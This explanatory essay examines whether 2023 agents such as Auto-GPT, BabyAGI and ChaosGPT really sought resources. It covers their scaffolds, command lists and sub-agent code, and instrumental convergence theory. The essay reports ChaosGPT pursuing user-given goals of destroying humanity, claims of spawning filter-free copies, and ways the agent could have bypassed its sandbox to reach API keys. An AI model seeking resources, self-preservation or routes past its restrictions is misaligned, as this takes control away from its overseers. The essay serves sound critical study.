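# Resource-seeking in AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT in 2023: what the agents did and what it showed

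## The three projects and the theory they seemed to confirm

Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT were projects from March and April 2023 in which people outside the AI laboratories connected OpenAI's language models to simple looping programs and gave them open-ended goals. Stories soon spread of agents that recruited helpers, went after money or, in ChaosGPT's case, looked for ways to destroy humanity. The stories caused alarm partly because a few computer scientists and philosophers had predicted since 2007 that a capable AI system would try to obtain money, computing power and copies of itself almost regardless of its goal, and these agents appeared to do so. Whether they really sought such resources depends on what the user typed, what the program offered and what the model came up with, details that are easily lost in retelling.

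### Why a language model needs a second program

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It takes in a passage, computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. OpenAI further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models relevant here, to answer questions and follow instructions. Most people encountered them through the ChatGPT website.

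The output is still only text. If someone asks GPT-4 to order printer paper, it may write a flawless order, but no paper will arrive because nothing sends the order to a shop. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, an early news report on the new agents, noted that GPT-4 "normally just outputs words". After finishing an answer, the model also does nothing until someone sends it more text.

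In March 2023, in a craze called HustleGPT, people treated ChatGPT as a business co-founder. They started with 100 dollars, asked it how to make the money grow, and followed its instructions by hand. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, followed their progress on Twitter and was tempted to join, but thought he was too busy. He recalled in *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he instead asked himself, "could you just remove the person from that equation?" He gave himself a weekend to prototype an autonomous startup founder. The idea of a program that builds a business therefore came from Nakajima, before his agent had run.

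The software that takes the person's place is called a scaffold. It is ordinary code that sends the model a goal, reads the reply, carries out any command in the reply and returns the result. A language model and its scaffold, working together over many steps, make up an agent. The agent loop is the repeated cycle of prompt (the text the model receives at each step), output, action and result. The documentation of AutoGPT (earlier spelled Auto-GPT) describes the method as letting a model "decide what to do over and over" while the results of its actions go back into the prompt. The documentation calls the program an agent because it can execute actions on a user's behalf.

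A model can act only through its scaffold. It can write that it will search for paper suppliers, but a search happens only if a programmer has written code that recognises the request and runs it. The programmer therefore largely determines what the agent can obtain, although a broad command, such as one that runs any code the model writes, leaves many possibilities open.

### Who made what, and when

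| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Late March | Nakajima describes his task-driven agent in a Twitter thread; he then publishes open-source code for it under the name BabyAGI |
| 30 March | Toran Bruce Richards uploads Auto-GPT to GitHub, a site where programmers share code |
| 5 April | An anonymous user of Auto-GPT posts the ChaosGPT video on YouTube |

Nakajima's agent was released first, by only a few days. He told Kahn that he had wanted to see whether GPT-4 could run a whole company. When he tweeted about the prototype, a friend named it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual work a person can. By his account, he realised only then that the program would be more useful for working through task lists in general than for founding a startup.

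The code Nakajima released was 105 lines long, ran three prompts in a loop, and could not do anything in the outside world. Kahn reports that the original version did not execute its responses, and Nakajima later said "it was all language". Other developers, including the team behind LangChain (a toolkit for linking prompts together), soon built versions that did act on the internet. A report from April 2023 that "BabyAGI" did something online may therefore describe somebody else's program.

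Nakajima's accounts conflict slightly on whether he built the agent before GPT-4 came out. Months afterwards, he said on The Cognitive Revolution that he had built it "before GPT-4, I think". But in an April 2023 email to Fortune he wrote of a company run by GPT-4, and his thread appeared about two weeks after that model's release. The email is the more reliable account because he wrote it closer to the events.

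Richards is the founder and lead developer of Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that tries to apply video game software techniques to other fields. According to the project's documentation, the idea for Auto-GPT came from the release of GPT-4. Richards uploaded the code sixteen days after that release. Auto-GPT went further than the first BabyAGI because its scaffold carried out the commands the model wrote. By default, the user had to approve every action, but a setting called continuous mode removed that step.

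Kahn used "AutoGPT" as the name for a category of software and counted BabyAGI as one version of it, which makes Nakajima's program sound like an offshoot of Richards's. But the two men wrote separate programs at about the same time, thousands of miles apart.

ChaosGPT was the name that went with a list of goals given to Auto-GPT, not a program in its own right. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, a user supplied the goals, which included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Some of the coverage blurred this. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) reported that an anonymous YouTuber had developed "a malicious GPT variant", as though someone had trained a hostile model. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* described it more exactly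 as a modified Auto-GPT running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface. On that description, the user typed malicious instructions into the same model that OpenAI sold to its other customers. The word "modified" doesn't make clear how much the user also changed the scaffold, which matters for interpreting the run.

The date of the video is also slightly uncertain. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, gives 5 April, but Vice reported on 7 April that the video had gone up the day before.

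### Instrumental convergence

These projects seemed to confirm a prediction that goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

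Omohundro's usual example is a chess-playing robot. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, gives the reasoning in its shortest form. If the robot's goal is to win at chess, it takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve that. It can't play once it is switched off, so actions that prevent this rank above actions that allow it. Better algorithms win more games, so self-improvement ranks high as well. Space, time, matter and free energy make almost any task easier, so the robot has reason to gather them and no reason of its own to avoid hurting others on the way. The argument requires only a goal, a choice of actions and enough ability to compare their results, not greed or fear. Replacing chess with another goal leads to much the same actions.

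*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later essay on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, specifies resources that would benefit the robot: computing power to run its algorithms, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. The robot might also copy itself, or create "proxy agents" that promote its goals, so that losing any one copy would matter less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it is told to achieve or pursues for their own sake, from instrumental subgoals, which it pursues only because they help it reach a final goal. For a person saving for a house, money is a subgoal and the house is closer to a final goal.

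According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents with different final goals are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and acquiring resources.

The second step has conditions that popular versions tend to omit. The thesis is about agents intelligent enough to see that a resource would help, and Bostrom mostly has in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. An agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often do better not to try. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns,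 although filing them is a fairly convergent subgoal in modern societies.

Not everyone accepted the argument or its scope. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, took Omohundro to be making a claim about AIs "of the kind we already have". It also judged as misguided the magazine article on the dangers of AI that had led its author to Omohundro's paper. The doubt is easy to share for existing programs. An ordinary chess program, for example, can only choose among legal moves, none of which would get it another computer. Omohundro's abstract refers to "sufficiently advanced" systems without specifying how advanced they must be.

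Later critics disputed the thesis itself. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tested it with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. This is a more limited result than a general tendency to seek resources. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenged the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems will seek power.

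This background helps explain why the agents of 2023 caused a stir. The thesis had rested mostly on thought experiments, and the chess-program objection worked because existing programs could take so few actions. Auto-GPT gave a general-purpose model access to the internet and the means to act there. An agent that asked for money would match Omohundro's robot with its chess tutors, and one that started a copy of itself or opened a second model call to help with the work would match his proxy agents. Someone who knew the theory could reasonably have felt that its prediction was coming true on a home computer.

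Until we know what produced the behaviour, however, the resemblance is only superficial. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that machines would ask for money because money serves whatever other goals the machines have. Bostrom's paper opens with a warning about people who see minds in very simple programs, and it cites ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as the classic case.

### Four reasons why an agent might seek a resource

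Resource-seeking here means trying to obtain money, computing power, helpers, access or influence, for any reason. An agent built from a language model and a scaffold can do this for four reasons. All the examples below are invented.

1. The user made the resource the final goal. Someone tells an agent to earn as much as it can by reselling second-hand bicycles, and it looks for money.
2. The user or the prompt named the resource as a means. Someone tells an agent to organise a school reunion and to begin by raising 500 dollars from former pupils. Money is a subgoal this time, but a person chose it.
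3. The scaffold listed the resource as an available command. Someone asks an agent to translate a cookbook, and the prompt that the scaffold sends with every step includes "rent a server" on a menu of ten commands. At some point the model picks it.
4. The model arrived at the resource unprompted, because it served another goal. Someone asks an agent to sort a museum's photographs of beetles and gives it commands for reading files, moving files and writing to the curator. No text that the model receives mentions hardware. Halfway through, the agent writes to the curator to ask for a second computer, on the ground that the sorting would then finish sooner.

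Only the beetle case is direct evidence for instrumental convergence. An observation supports a thesis to the extent that it would be unexpected if the thesis were false. A model that follows instructions will look for bicycle profits and collect the reunion money whether or not Bostrom is right, so those two cases are almost no evidence for his claim. The agents may still be dangerous, because an agent that pursues money on its user's instructions can do harm, but that harm comes from obedience and would need a different remedy.

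The rented server is the hardest of the four to judge. The model chose that command over nine others and may have chosen well, but a program trained to continue text tends to use the commands it is given. One such choice can't show whether the model reasoned its way to a subgoal or just used a command because it was listed, though a pattern of choices could. If the model rented servers only for tasks that needed them, and still looked for computing power after someone deleted the command from the list, the list would begin to fail as an explanation.

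Even the request for a second computer would be only one data point. The thesis is about many agents with many goals, so it would gain real support only if agents made the same request when given very different tasks, such as transcribing a choir's recordings or checking a town's bus timetables. Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the agent was imitating stories about ambitious machines, which are common in the text language models learn from.

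Classifying a real episode requires three documents: the goals as the user typed them, the full prompt with its list of commands, and the log of what the model wrote and what the scaffold executed. A screenshot of an agent announcing that it needs funds shows only part of the log. Each request also has to be classified separately, because one run can contain several kinds. The bicycle agent looks for money because its user told it to. If it then asked for access to the user's email account, which nobody had mentioned, in order to answer buyers faster, that request would belong in the same category as the beetle example.

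## How Auto-GPT turned a goal into actions

Several copies of Auto-GPT's full prompt survive from April 2023, along with much of the code that put it together. A reader can use them to trace a goal from what the user typed to an action on the internet, and to see which words came from the user, the scaffold or the model.

The program worked in a cycle:

1. The user types a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals.
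2. The scaffold inserts these into a long standard prompt and sends it to the model.
3. The model returns some "thoughts" and one command.
4. The scaffold shows the command to the user and runs it if the user approves.
5. The scaffold records the reply and the result, builds a new prompt that includes them, and goes back to step 2.

The model keeps nothing between cycles, so each prompt has to include any necessary information about the goal or earlier steps.

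### The goal and the text around it

In *Auto-GPT*, a blog post from 23 April, Corin (2023) described a third attempt to get useful work out of the program. He named one of the agents "Chef-GPT" and gave it the role "an AI that helps me find recipes for a dinner party". He then typed four goals: three appetisers, two main courses, two desserts and a grocery list. The program saved the name, role and goals in a settings file. If a user left the goals blank, it used a default set about running businesses.

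The scaffold supplied the rest of the first prompt. A developer with the username stevenic copied it out in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, an April 2023 thread on OpenAI's community forum. His test agent, "Story-GPT", had one goal: "write a short story about flowers". The scaffold surrounded those six words with several hundred more.

The prompt gave the agent's name and role, then an instruction that its decisions "must always be made independently without seeking user assistance" and another to pursue simple strategies "with no legal complications". The goal followed, and then four constraints. One repeated the earlier instruction as "No user assistance", and another limited the model to a list of commands. Under the other two, the model had to save important information to files immediately, because its short-term memory was short, and think of similar events when it could not recall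 something.

An agent that kept going without consulting anyone, or that quickly saved notes to disk, was therefore following its instructions. Neither behavior shows that the model had worked out for itself that independence or a better memory would help it.

Below the commands, a section headed "Resources" listed internet access, long-term memory, GPT-3.5 helpers for simple tasks, and file output. The agent already had these, so it did not need to seek them. The last group of rules, under "Performance Evaluation", required the model to review its actions continuously, criticise its "big-picture behavior" constantly, reflect on past decisions, and finish in as few steps as possible because "every command has a cost".

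*AutoGPT's Prompt*, a short web note, reproduces a prompt time-stamped 18 April 2023. After the standard text came the date and time, the line "This reminds you of these events from your past:", and then an instruction to determine the next command. No events are listed in this copy, presumably because the agent had only just started. The instruction comes last because memories and old messages higher up can distract the model from choosing a command.

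### The commands

The list in stevenic's copy had twenty commands.

| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Searching and reading the web | google, browse_website |
| Working with files | write_to_file, read_file, append_to_file, delete_file, search_files |
| Working with code | clone_repository, evaluate_code, improve_code, write_tests, execute_python_file |
| Starting and managing helper agents | start_agent, message_agent, list_agents, delete_agent |
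| Making images and posting | generate_image, send_tweet |
| Waiting and stopping | do_nothing, task_complete |

Most commands had blanks for the model to fill in. To use browse_website, for example, the model had to supply a web address and a question, and the scaffold returned an answer to that question instead of the whole page. The model could end its own run at any step by choosing task_complete, which was labeled "Task Complete (Shutdown)".

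None of the listed commands let the model buy anything, open an account or ask the user a question. But it could use write_to_file and execute_python_file to write and run a program that attempted any of these.

The list also changed between versions. The copy from 18 April has nineteen commands. It lacks clone_repository and send_tweet but includes execute_shell, which passes an instruction directly to the computer's operating system. According to AutoGPT's *Releases*, the project's notes on each new version, version 0.4.0 removed send_tweet from the main program and left Twitter to optional add-ons. Version 0.4.3 retired write_tests and improve_code. How to interpret a transcript of an agent posting to Twitter therefore depends partly on whether that version's prompt offered the command.

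Some evidence suggests that the choice of commands shaped the agent's behaviour. After working through Auto-GPT's prompt, stevenic wrote a simpler program with an "ask" command, which let the model ask the user questions. When he requested the number of a nearby plumber, the model first asked where he lived. He wrote in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* that this addition "completely changes the tone of the prompt". He also tried a general command for running JavaScript code, but the model used it for all sorts of odd purposes, so he replaced it with one limited to arithmetic. This was not a controlled comparison, because he had also removed much of the rest of the prompt. Still, it suggests that how independent an agent appeared could depend heavily on whether its programmer had given it a way to ask the user questions.

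### Why the agent seemed to think aloud

The model had to reply in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that a program can find it. The scaffold ran whatever was in the part of the reply labeled "command". The other part, "thoughts", had five fields: "text", "reasoning", "plan", "criticism" and "speak".

Auto-GPT's prompt required the model to explain itself, lay out a long-term plan and criticize its own work. Many viewers found the resulting thoughts uncanny. The prompt described the "criticism" field as "constructive self-criticism", and the model had to fill it in at every step, whatever the goal. The "speak" field held a summary for the user, and an optional speech mode added a synthetic voice.

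The thoughts came before the command in the format, so a plan that the model had just written could influence the command it wrote next. In his tests, stevenic ran into problems when he removed "reasoning", but he was not convinced that "criticism" was necessary. Such text could influence a model's choice without revealing the real reasons for it.

The strict format also caused failures, because a reply with one bracket missing is not valid JSON. According to stevenic, the models, especially GPT-3.5, sometimes added or dropped a bracket. He said they also sometimes left out the command or invented one that was not on the list. When his own program sent the error message back, the model usually corrected the mistake. According to AutoGPT's notes for version 0.4.1, several JSON fixes made it select and execute commands more reliably.

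### The first steps of a story about flowers

To see what the prompt produced, stevenic ran it through GPT-4 by hand and fed the results back in himself, which the scaffold would normally do. He fixed faults in the prompt as he found them. His example shows how GPT-4 responded to Auto-GPT's instructions, but not how the finished program behaved on its own.

The first reply looked like this, in summary:

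| Field | What the prompt required | What GPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| text | A thought | It needs to write a short story about flowers |
| reasoning | Reasoning | The user set this task and presumably wants something original and coherent |
| plan | A short bulleted list with the long-term plan | Seven steps, from research to delivery |
| criticism | Constructive self-criticism | Avoid plagiarism, clichés and too much complexity |
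| speak | A summary to say to the user | It will research, write and edit the story, then send it |
| command | One command with its details | google, with the search "types of flowers and their meanings" |

The seven steps were to research flowers and their meanings, think of story ideas, choose and outline the best one, write a draft and save it to a file, edit the draft, generate a cover image, and tweet the story and the image to the user.

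The user had asked for a story, and GPT-4 added the cover image and the tweet. Both additions correspond to commands on the list. The list had no command for handing over finished work, and send_tweet was the only one that sent text to people. GPT-4 most likely drew up its plan from the available commands, which would explain why it planned a tweet to deliver a short story to one person. Someone who saw only the plan might have concluded that the agent wanted an audience.

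The search was a sensible start. It returned the meanings of seven kinds of rose, including purity for white, jealousy for yellow and love at first sight for lavender. Auto-GPT added that list to the next prompt, along with the model's first reply and another instruction to determine the next command. The six-word goal hadn't changed, but the model now had a plan and search results to work from.

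### Approval and continuous mode

After each action, the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" to let the agent continue or "exit" to stop the program, according to a copy of Auto-GPT's README (the introductory page that comes with the code) archived on 9 April 2023. A later version of Auto-GPT, the one Corin used, also let the user type feedback, which the scaffold passed on to the model.

Approval worked best for simple actions. A user could quickly judge a proposed web search by reading the search terms. But a request to run a Python program included only the file name, so a careful user had to read the code earlier, when the agent wrote it.

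Users could skip approval by adding "--continuous" to the start command, which switched on continuous mode, and could stop the program by pressing Ctrl+C. The README advised against the mode, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". The agent could run forever because, without a person at the keyboard, the cycle continued until the model issued task_complete or something broke. Every cycle cost the user money.

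The standard prompt was the same in both modes and contained the words "No user assistance" even when someone was approving every step. A transcript in which an agent appears to act alone therefore does not show whether anyone was supervising it.

### Why runs got stuck

Corin's post is a good record of an ordinary run from April 2023. His first agent, Finance-GPT, had three goals: identify stocks and funds to buy, draw up a list of trades, and keep evaluating the portfolio. In the first cycle it searched for "current state of the financial market". It then looked for the best-performing stocks and funds, and downloaded an article from Forbes. Although the model had written in its first "criticism" that it should not rely too heavily on any one source, it then kept trying to download the same article, even when Corin told it to find some mutual funds worth buying.

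Other users had the same problem. In the forum post *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a user reported that an agent meant to advertise a non-profit organisation did its research or brainstorming step more than twenty times in a row. The user asked it in various ways to move on, but this did not help.

Part of the explanation is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, a surviving copy of the file that assembled the prompt, shows how the scaffold divided this space. The default limit was 4,000 tokens for the prompt and reply together. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so the limit was about 3,000 words, not the 4,000 words given in the prompt.

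The scaffold reserved 1,000 tokens for the reply, which left 3,000 for the prompt. The standard instructions, the date and the retrieved memories could take up to 2,500 of these. At worst, the closing instruction and the recent messages had to share about 500 tokens, or some 375 words. The scaffold added recent messages starting with the newest, and stopped at the first one that did not fit. A single long search result could therefore cause the scaffold to leave out that result and every message before it.

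A second store of text, the long-term memory, was supposed to make up for this. After each cycle, the scaffold saved the model's reply and the result there. The memory could be kept in Pinecone, a commercial database that finds passages with similar meanings. Before building the next prompt, the scaffold used the last nine messages as a search query and retrieved up to ten of the most similar memories.

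This probably made matters worse for an agent that was already stuck. If the latest messages were about a failed attempt to download an article, the most similar memories were likely to be earlier attempts. The scaffold put these under the line about "events from your past" and sent them to a model trained to continue text, and another attempt was a natural continuation. The search selected memories by similarity, so it did not separate finished steps from unfinished ones, and the scaffold did not check whether the model had just given the same command.

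Duplication may have added to the effect. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, stevenic noted that each reply seemed to enter the next prompt twice, once as a memory and once as part of the conversation. He recommended keeping recent events in the conversation, in their original order, and found that this worked when he entered the prompt by hand. However, he had tried only one task at that point, and a longer one might have needed the separate memory.

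Forgetting does not explain all of Corin's problems. He restarted Finance-GPT with the same goals, and this time it chose do_nothing. He typed "find me some tickers worth investing in", meaning the short codes that identify stocks. The model answered that it first had to analyse the current state of the portfolio, repeated its five-step plan word for word and chose do_nothing again. His message was short and recent, so it was almost certainly in the prompt. But the plan's first step required details of his investments, which were not in the goals, and the model had no command for asking him. It may have chosen do_nothing because that was the closest match on its list of commands to a plan it could not start.

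The cooking agents failed because of the questions they put to websites. For the dinner party, the model found an article on recipes and asked which appetisers were easy and could be made in advance. The page seemed to contain useful recipes but did not answer that exact question, so the agent got no further. Corin then reduced the task to finding one simple, healthy recipe and saving it to a file. The agent searched the same cookery site several times before suggesting a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that did not work. He found a similar recipe at another address and could not tell whether the site had moved the page or the model had made up the link. He concluded that the agent could "do a lot of activities" but could not really accomplish much.

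A weaker model may also have caused some of these failures. The README described the program as "driven by GPT-4", but in the surviving copy of *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, the step that chose each command used the setting for the faster, cheaper model, which was GPT-3.5 by default. A programmer's note there called for making the model adjustable. According to AutoGPT's release notes, GPT-4 became the default for choosing commands "once again" only in version 0.4.4. GPT-3.5 may therefore have made the decisions in a run from the spring of 2023 that people remember as GPT-4 acting on its own.

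## What "spawning sub-agents" meant in practice

A sub-agent is a further model call or chat that an agent opens to hand over part of its task. In Auto-GPT, it was a saved conversation with a language model, though the word suggests a second program that works on its own and might recruit others. Four of Auto-GPT's commands dealt with other agents: start_agent, message_agent, list_agents and delete_agent. These commands probably inspired much of the talk about Auto-GPT "spawning" assistants or copies of itself.

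### What the four commands did

The code for these commands survives in Abid's *AutoGPT*, a copy that Ali Abid uploaded around spring 2023 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs. Other versions from those months may have differed in detail.

| Command | What the main agent supplied | What the scaffold did | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| start_agent | A name, a short task description and a prompt | Opened a new chat and sent two messages | The sub-agent's number and its answer to the prompt |
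| message_agent | The sub-agent's number and a message | Added the message to that chat and called the model | The model's reply |
| list_agents | Nothing | Looked up the saved chats | Each sub-agent's number and task description |
| delete_agent | The sub-agent's number | Deleted the saved chat | A confirmation, or a note that no such agent existed |

When the main agent, the one the user had set up, chose the start_agent command, the scaffold opened a chat, by default with GPT-3.5. According to AutoGPT's code for the commands, the scaffold's first message gave the sub-agent its name and told it to reply "Acknowledged". The second message was the prompt the main agent had written.

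That prompt was the only information the sub-agent received about its job. The scaffold kept the task description as a label for list_agents and never sent it to the sub-agent. The sub-agent also didn't receive the user's goals, the main agent's memories or the standard instructions, which included the list of commands and the advice to avoid "legal complications".

In speech mode, the program played a scripted exchange between itself and each new sub-agent. A synthetic voice gave the sub-agent's name, followed by "here, Reporting for duty!", and the program then greeted the sub-agent and read out its task. The programmers had written both lines, leaving blanks for the name and task. The program played the first line before it had contacted the model, and it sent neither line to the sub-agent.

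### Whether agents could start other agents

In this version, a sub-agent could not start another agent. AutoGPT's agent manager, the file that handled sub-agents, stored each one's task label, messages so far and model name. When the main agent sent a sub-agent a message, the scaffold added it to the chat, called the model once, saved the reply and passed it back.

A sub-agent ran only in response to a message, so it could not keep working while the main agent did something else. The scaffold kept the chats only in the program's memory, so they disappeared when the program stopped.

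A sub-agent could not issue commands either. It had no scaffold through which to act, so strictly speaking it was not an agent. AutoGPT's file for the main agent imported one function that found the command in a reply and another that ran it. The agent manager used neither and treated every reply as plain text. If a sub-agent had written a valid start_agent command, the main agent would have received it only as text.

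The agents formed a hierarchy with two levels. In the flower-story example, the main agent had two sub-agents, called "Idea Generator" and "Idea Evaluator". Each exchanged text only with the main agent and had no sub-agents of its own. The main agent could have created fifty more, but they would all have been on the second level too.

These four commands could not produce recursive growth, in which each sub-agent opens sub-agents of its own and those do the same. Such growth would be expensive and hard to supervise. If every agent opened two, the tenth generation below the main agent would contain 1,024 agents.

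In principle, there were ways around the limit. A sub-agent could recommend in its reply that the main agent start another sub-agent, although the new one would also be directly below the main agent. To launch a working copy of itself, the main agent would have had to run code, such as a Python program that called OpenAI's models in a loop or one that downloaded and started Auto-GPT.

The default settings made this harder. In Abid's *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT*, another copy of the code, they turned off operating-system commands and limited the agent's file commands to one folder. The settings file with the user's OpenAI key, the password that software needs to use the company's models, was outside that folder. If the model tried an operating-system command, the scaffold blocked it and returned a message that included "Do not attempt to bypass the restriction." The model might still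 have reached the key through a Python program, but it would have had to work that out for itself.

### The Idea Generator

In the flower-story run that stevenic recorded in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, GPT-4 searched the web and then used the start_agent command. It named the sub-agent "Idea Generator", described the task as generating story ideas based on flowers, and wrote a prompt that asked for a one-sentence story summary. The prompt included a template with blanks for a character, an action, a flower and a reason.

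It did not include the meanings GPT-4 had just looked up for the seven roses, and Auto-GPT had no other way of passing them on. The sub-agent would have had to rely on what GPT-3.5 had learned about flowers in training.

To fix this, stevenic added a fourth blank to start_agent, called "memory", and ran the step again. This time GPT-4 pasted in all seven roses. The sub-agent replied with a sentence about a woman who remembers her first love as she walks through a garden of white roses, with dark crimson ones standing for mourning.

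Later in the run, GPT-4 had eight story ideas and a set of ratings from the "Idea Evaluator". It wrote a short program to pick the idea with the highest rating, breaking ties by choosing the one with the longer explanation, and submitted the program to Auto-GPT's evaluate_code command. According to stevenic, this amounted to asking a model to guess the program's output. He replaced the step with a new command, "make_choice", which let GPT-4 choose a story directly and saved a model call. GPT-4 chose the story of a botanist who discovers a rare orchid in the Amazon rainforest.

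He came to think that the sub-agents were "100% not needed". A sub-agent was just another call to a language model, so it could not make any decision the main model couldn't make. Searching the web was different, he argued, because it brought in outside information.

The code supports his point about waste. Auto-GPT needed three model calls to get one sentence about roses: one in which the main agent chose start_agent, one for the sub-agent's "Acknowledged" and one for the sentence. stevenic reported that the number of model calls fell by about half when he removed all the agent-to-agent calls from his own program. He gave no counts and had changed much else in the prompt, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

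Saving money and context space were better reasons to delegate than the one in the flower story. If GPT-4 was the main agent, handing simple work to GPT-3.5 could save money on each call. The main agent's context window was crowded with instructions and memories, while a sub-agent's started almost empty, so in principle a sub-agent could have read a long document and returned a paragraph.

In this version, however, a sub-agent could not open files or web pages. The main agent had to include everything the sub-agent needed in its own reply, which had no room for a long document. The main agent also often ran on GPT-3.5, in which case it was delegating to the same model.

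### Proposals for deeper delegation

Some AutoGPT users wanted sub-agents to do much more. In September 2023, a developer opened a discussion on AutoGPT's GitHub page about what makes an agent succeed or fail. According to the discussion, dividing an agent's work among several smaller prompts uses many more tokens and mostly helps with complex tasks. That fits the flower story, in which a simple task had a lot of overhead.

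A commenter there described experiments with a command called "compile_plan". It would keep splitting a plan into smaller steps until each one matched a built-in function and fitted into the context window. Sub-agents would then carry out the steps recursively, as one function in a program calls another and waits for its result.

This was full recursion, and the commenter wanted it because smaller, self-contained tasks would make better use of a limited context window. The design required steps that depended on little or no outside information, which would have avoided the problem of the missing roses. But many tasks are hard to divide that way. For example, coming up with a good idea for a story about the meaning of flowers depends on knowing what the flowers mean.

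The commenter linked the plan to an earlier GitHub entry about delegating independent tasks to sub-agents. That entry was number 70, and GitHub numbers a project's entries in order, so interest in delegation probably began early in Auto-GPT's history. But the commenter described recursive delegation as an idea they had "tinkered" with, not a feature people were using. A later contribution, AutoGPT's *feat(agent): Draft of agent group feature*, was also a draft. The sub-agents in the spring 2023 code were separate chats that all reported to one main agent.

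### The evidence that agents copied themselves

Some of the confusion came from the word "recursive". Fast Company Middle East explained that some people called agents recursive "because they run in a loop", basing each question to the model on the previous result. Auto-GPT was recursive in that sense even if it never started a sub-agent.

Other descriptions were easier to misread. In May 2023, Wikipedia's article on Auto-GPT described the program as writing and revising "its own prompts to recursive instances", which a reader could easily take to mean that agents were starting other agents. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi compared the program's sub-tasks to recursive function calls, which divide a job until each piece is small enough to do directly. The comparison fits the later proposal for "compile_plan" better than it fits the sub-agent code.

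Zvi was writing largely about what such programs might become. His first answer on what Auto-GPT had accomplished so far was "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he then acknowledged some reports that it was useful for market research.

Soon after the ChaosGPT video appeared, an online commenter wrote that the agent had tried to spawn copies of ChatGPT with their content filters bypassed. This is hearsay, since the commenter was describing someone else's video. ChaosGPT did ask a sub-agent for help, and the sub-agent refused, but that sub-agent was a chat with GPT-3.5, not a copy of ChaosGPT. The start_agent command in the surviving code also had no option for turning off a model's safety training, so an agent could only try to persuade the model to ignore it.

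No log supports the stronger claim that an Auto-GPT agent launched a working copy of itself. The closest thing to a log is stevenic's transcript, in which GPT-4 issues a start_agent command and the result is a sentence about a rose garden, but stevenic was carrying out the scaffold's part by hand.

### An option on the list

Of the four reasons an agent might seek a resource, the one that best fits the Idea Generator is that the scaffold offered the resource. The prompt listed helpers under both commands and resources, so the model did not have to infer that they might be useful.

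GPT-4's output contains little evidence that it had concluded it needed help. Its plan for the story did not mention sub-agents. The thoughts it produced with the start_agent command were about generating ideas and did not explain why another model should do it. In the "criticism" field, GPT-4 wrote that too many ideas would be "inefficient and wasteful", yet it chose a command that required extra model calls. This isn't conclusive, but GPT-4 seems more likely to have picked a plausible command from the list it was given than to have been trying to gather helpers.

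A better test would be to remove the sub-agent commands and see whether the model still tried to get help. The simpler program that stevenic wrote came close to this, because it had none of those commands. In his published sample run, he asked for a roll of a twenty-sided die. GPT-4 used the arithmetic command, reported a 17 and did not try to involve another model. But rolling a die leaves nothing to delegate, so a fair test would need a long task on which help would make a difference.

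Delegation to sub-agents can do harm even when the scaffold suggested it. If an agent successfully divides a fraud among ten helpers, the victims are no better off because a programmer put start_agent on its list of commands. This is a good reason not to dismiss the episodes just because the idea came from the scaffold, but it makes the sub-agents' abilities more important. In the spring 2023 version, they could only write text, and the main agent could usually have written the same text with fewer calls.

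The scaffold did not pass the user's goals to sub-agents, so a sub-agent could judge a request only by the prompt it received. This could have become more dangerous with better models. If the main agent had asked for a polite email to a bank's customers as part of a fraud, the sub-agent might have had no reason to refuse.

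## Money and computing power: who asked for what

Auto-GPT's developers offered the model sub-agents as a means, but they suggested money as a goal. In the README archived on 9 April 2023, they described Auto-GPT as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth", so an agent that announced a plan to get rich was doing what they had advertised.

Stories about agents and money mixed up four things. Users told agents to make money. Running the agents cost money because OpenAI charged for every model call. The developers asked the public for donations to help pay their own OpenAI bills. And an agent might have asked for funds, passwords or computing power that nobody had mentioned to it. Only this last kind of request would be direct evidence for instrumental convergence, and no log of one from the spring of 2023 has come to light.

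### Net worth as the default goal

The log in Corin's post *Auto-GPT* includes the text of the program's set-up screen, where he entered his agent's role and goals. The example role was an AI that runs businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". The suggested goals were "Increase net worth", "Grow Twitter Account" and developing several businesses.

Bostrom argues that money is a means to almost any final goal, but Auto-GPT's examples made it the final goal, so an agent that pursued it was no evidence for his thesis. The same applies to influence, since an agent that schemed to gain followers may have done so only because its user had accepted the suggestion about Twitter.

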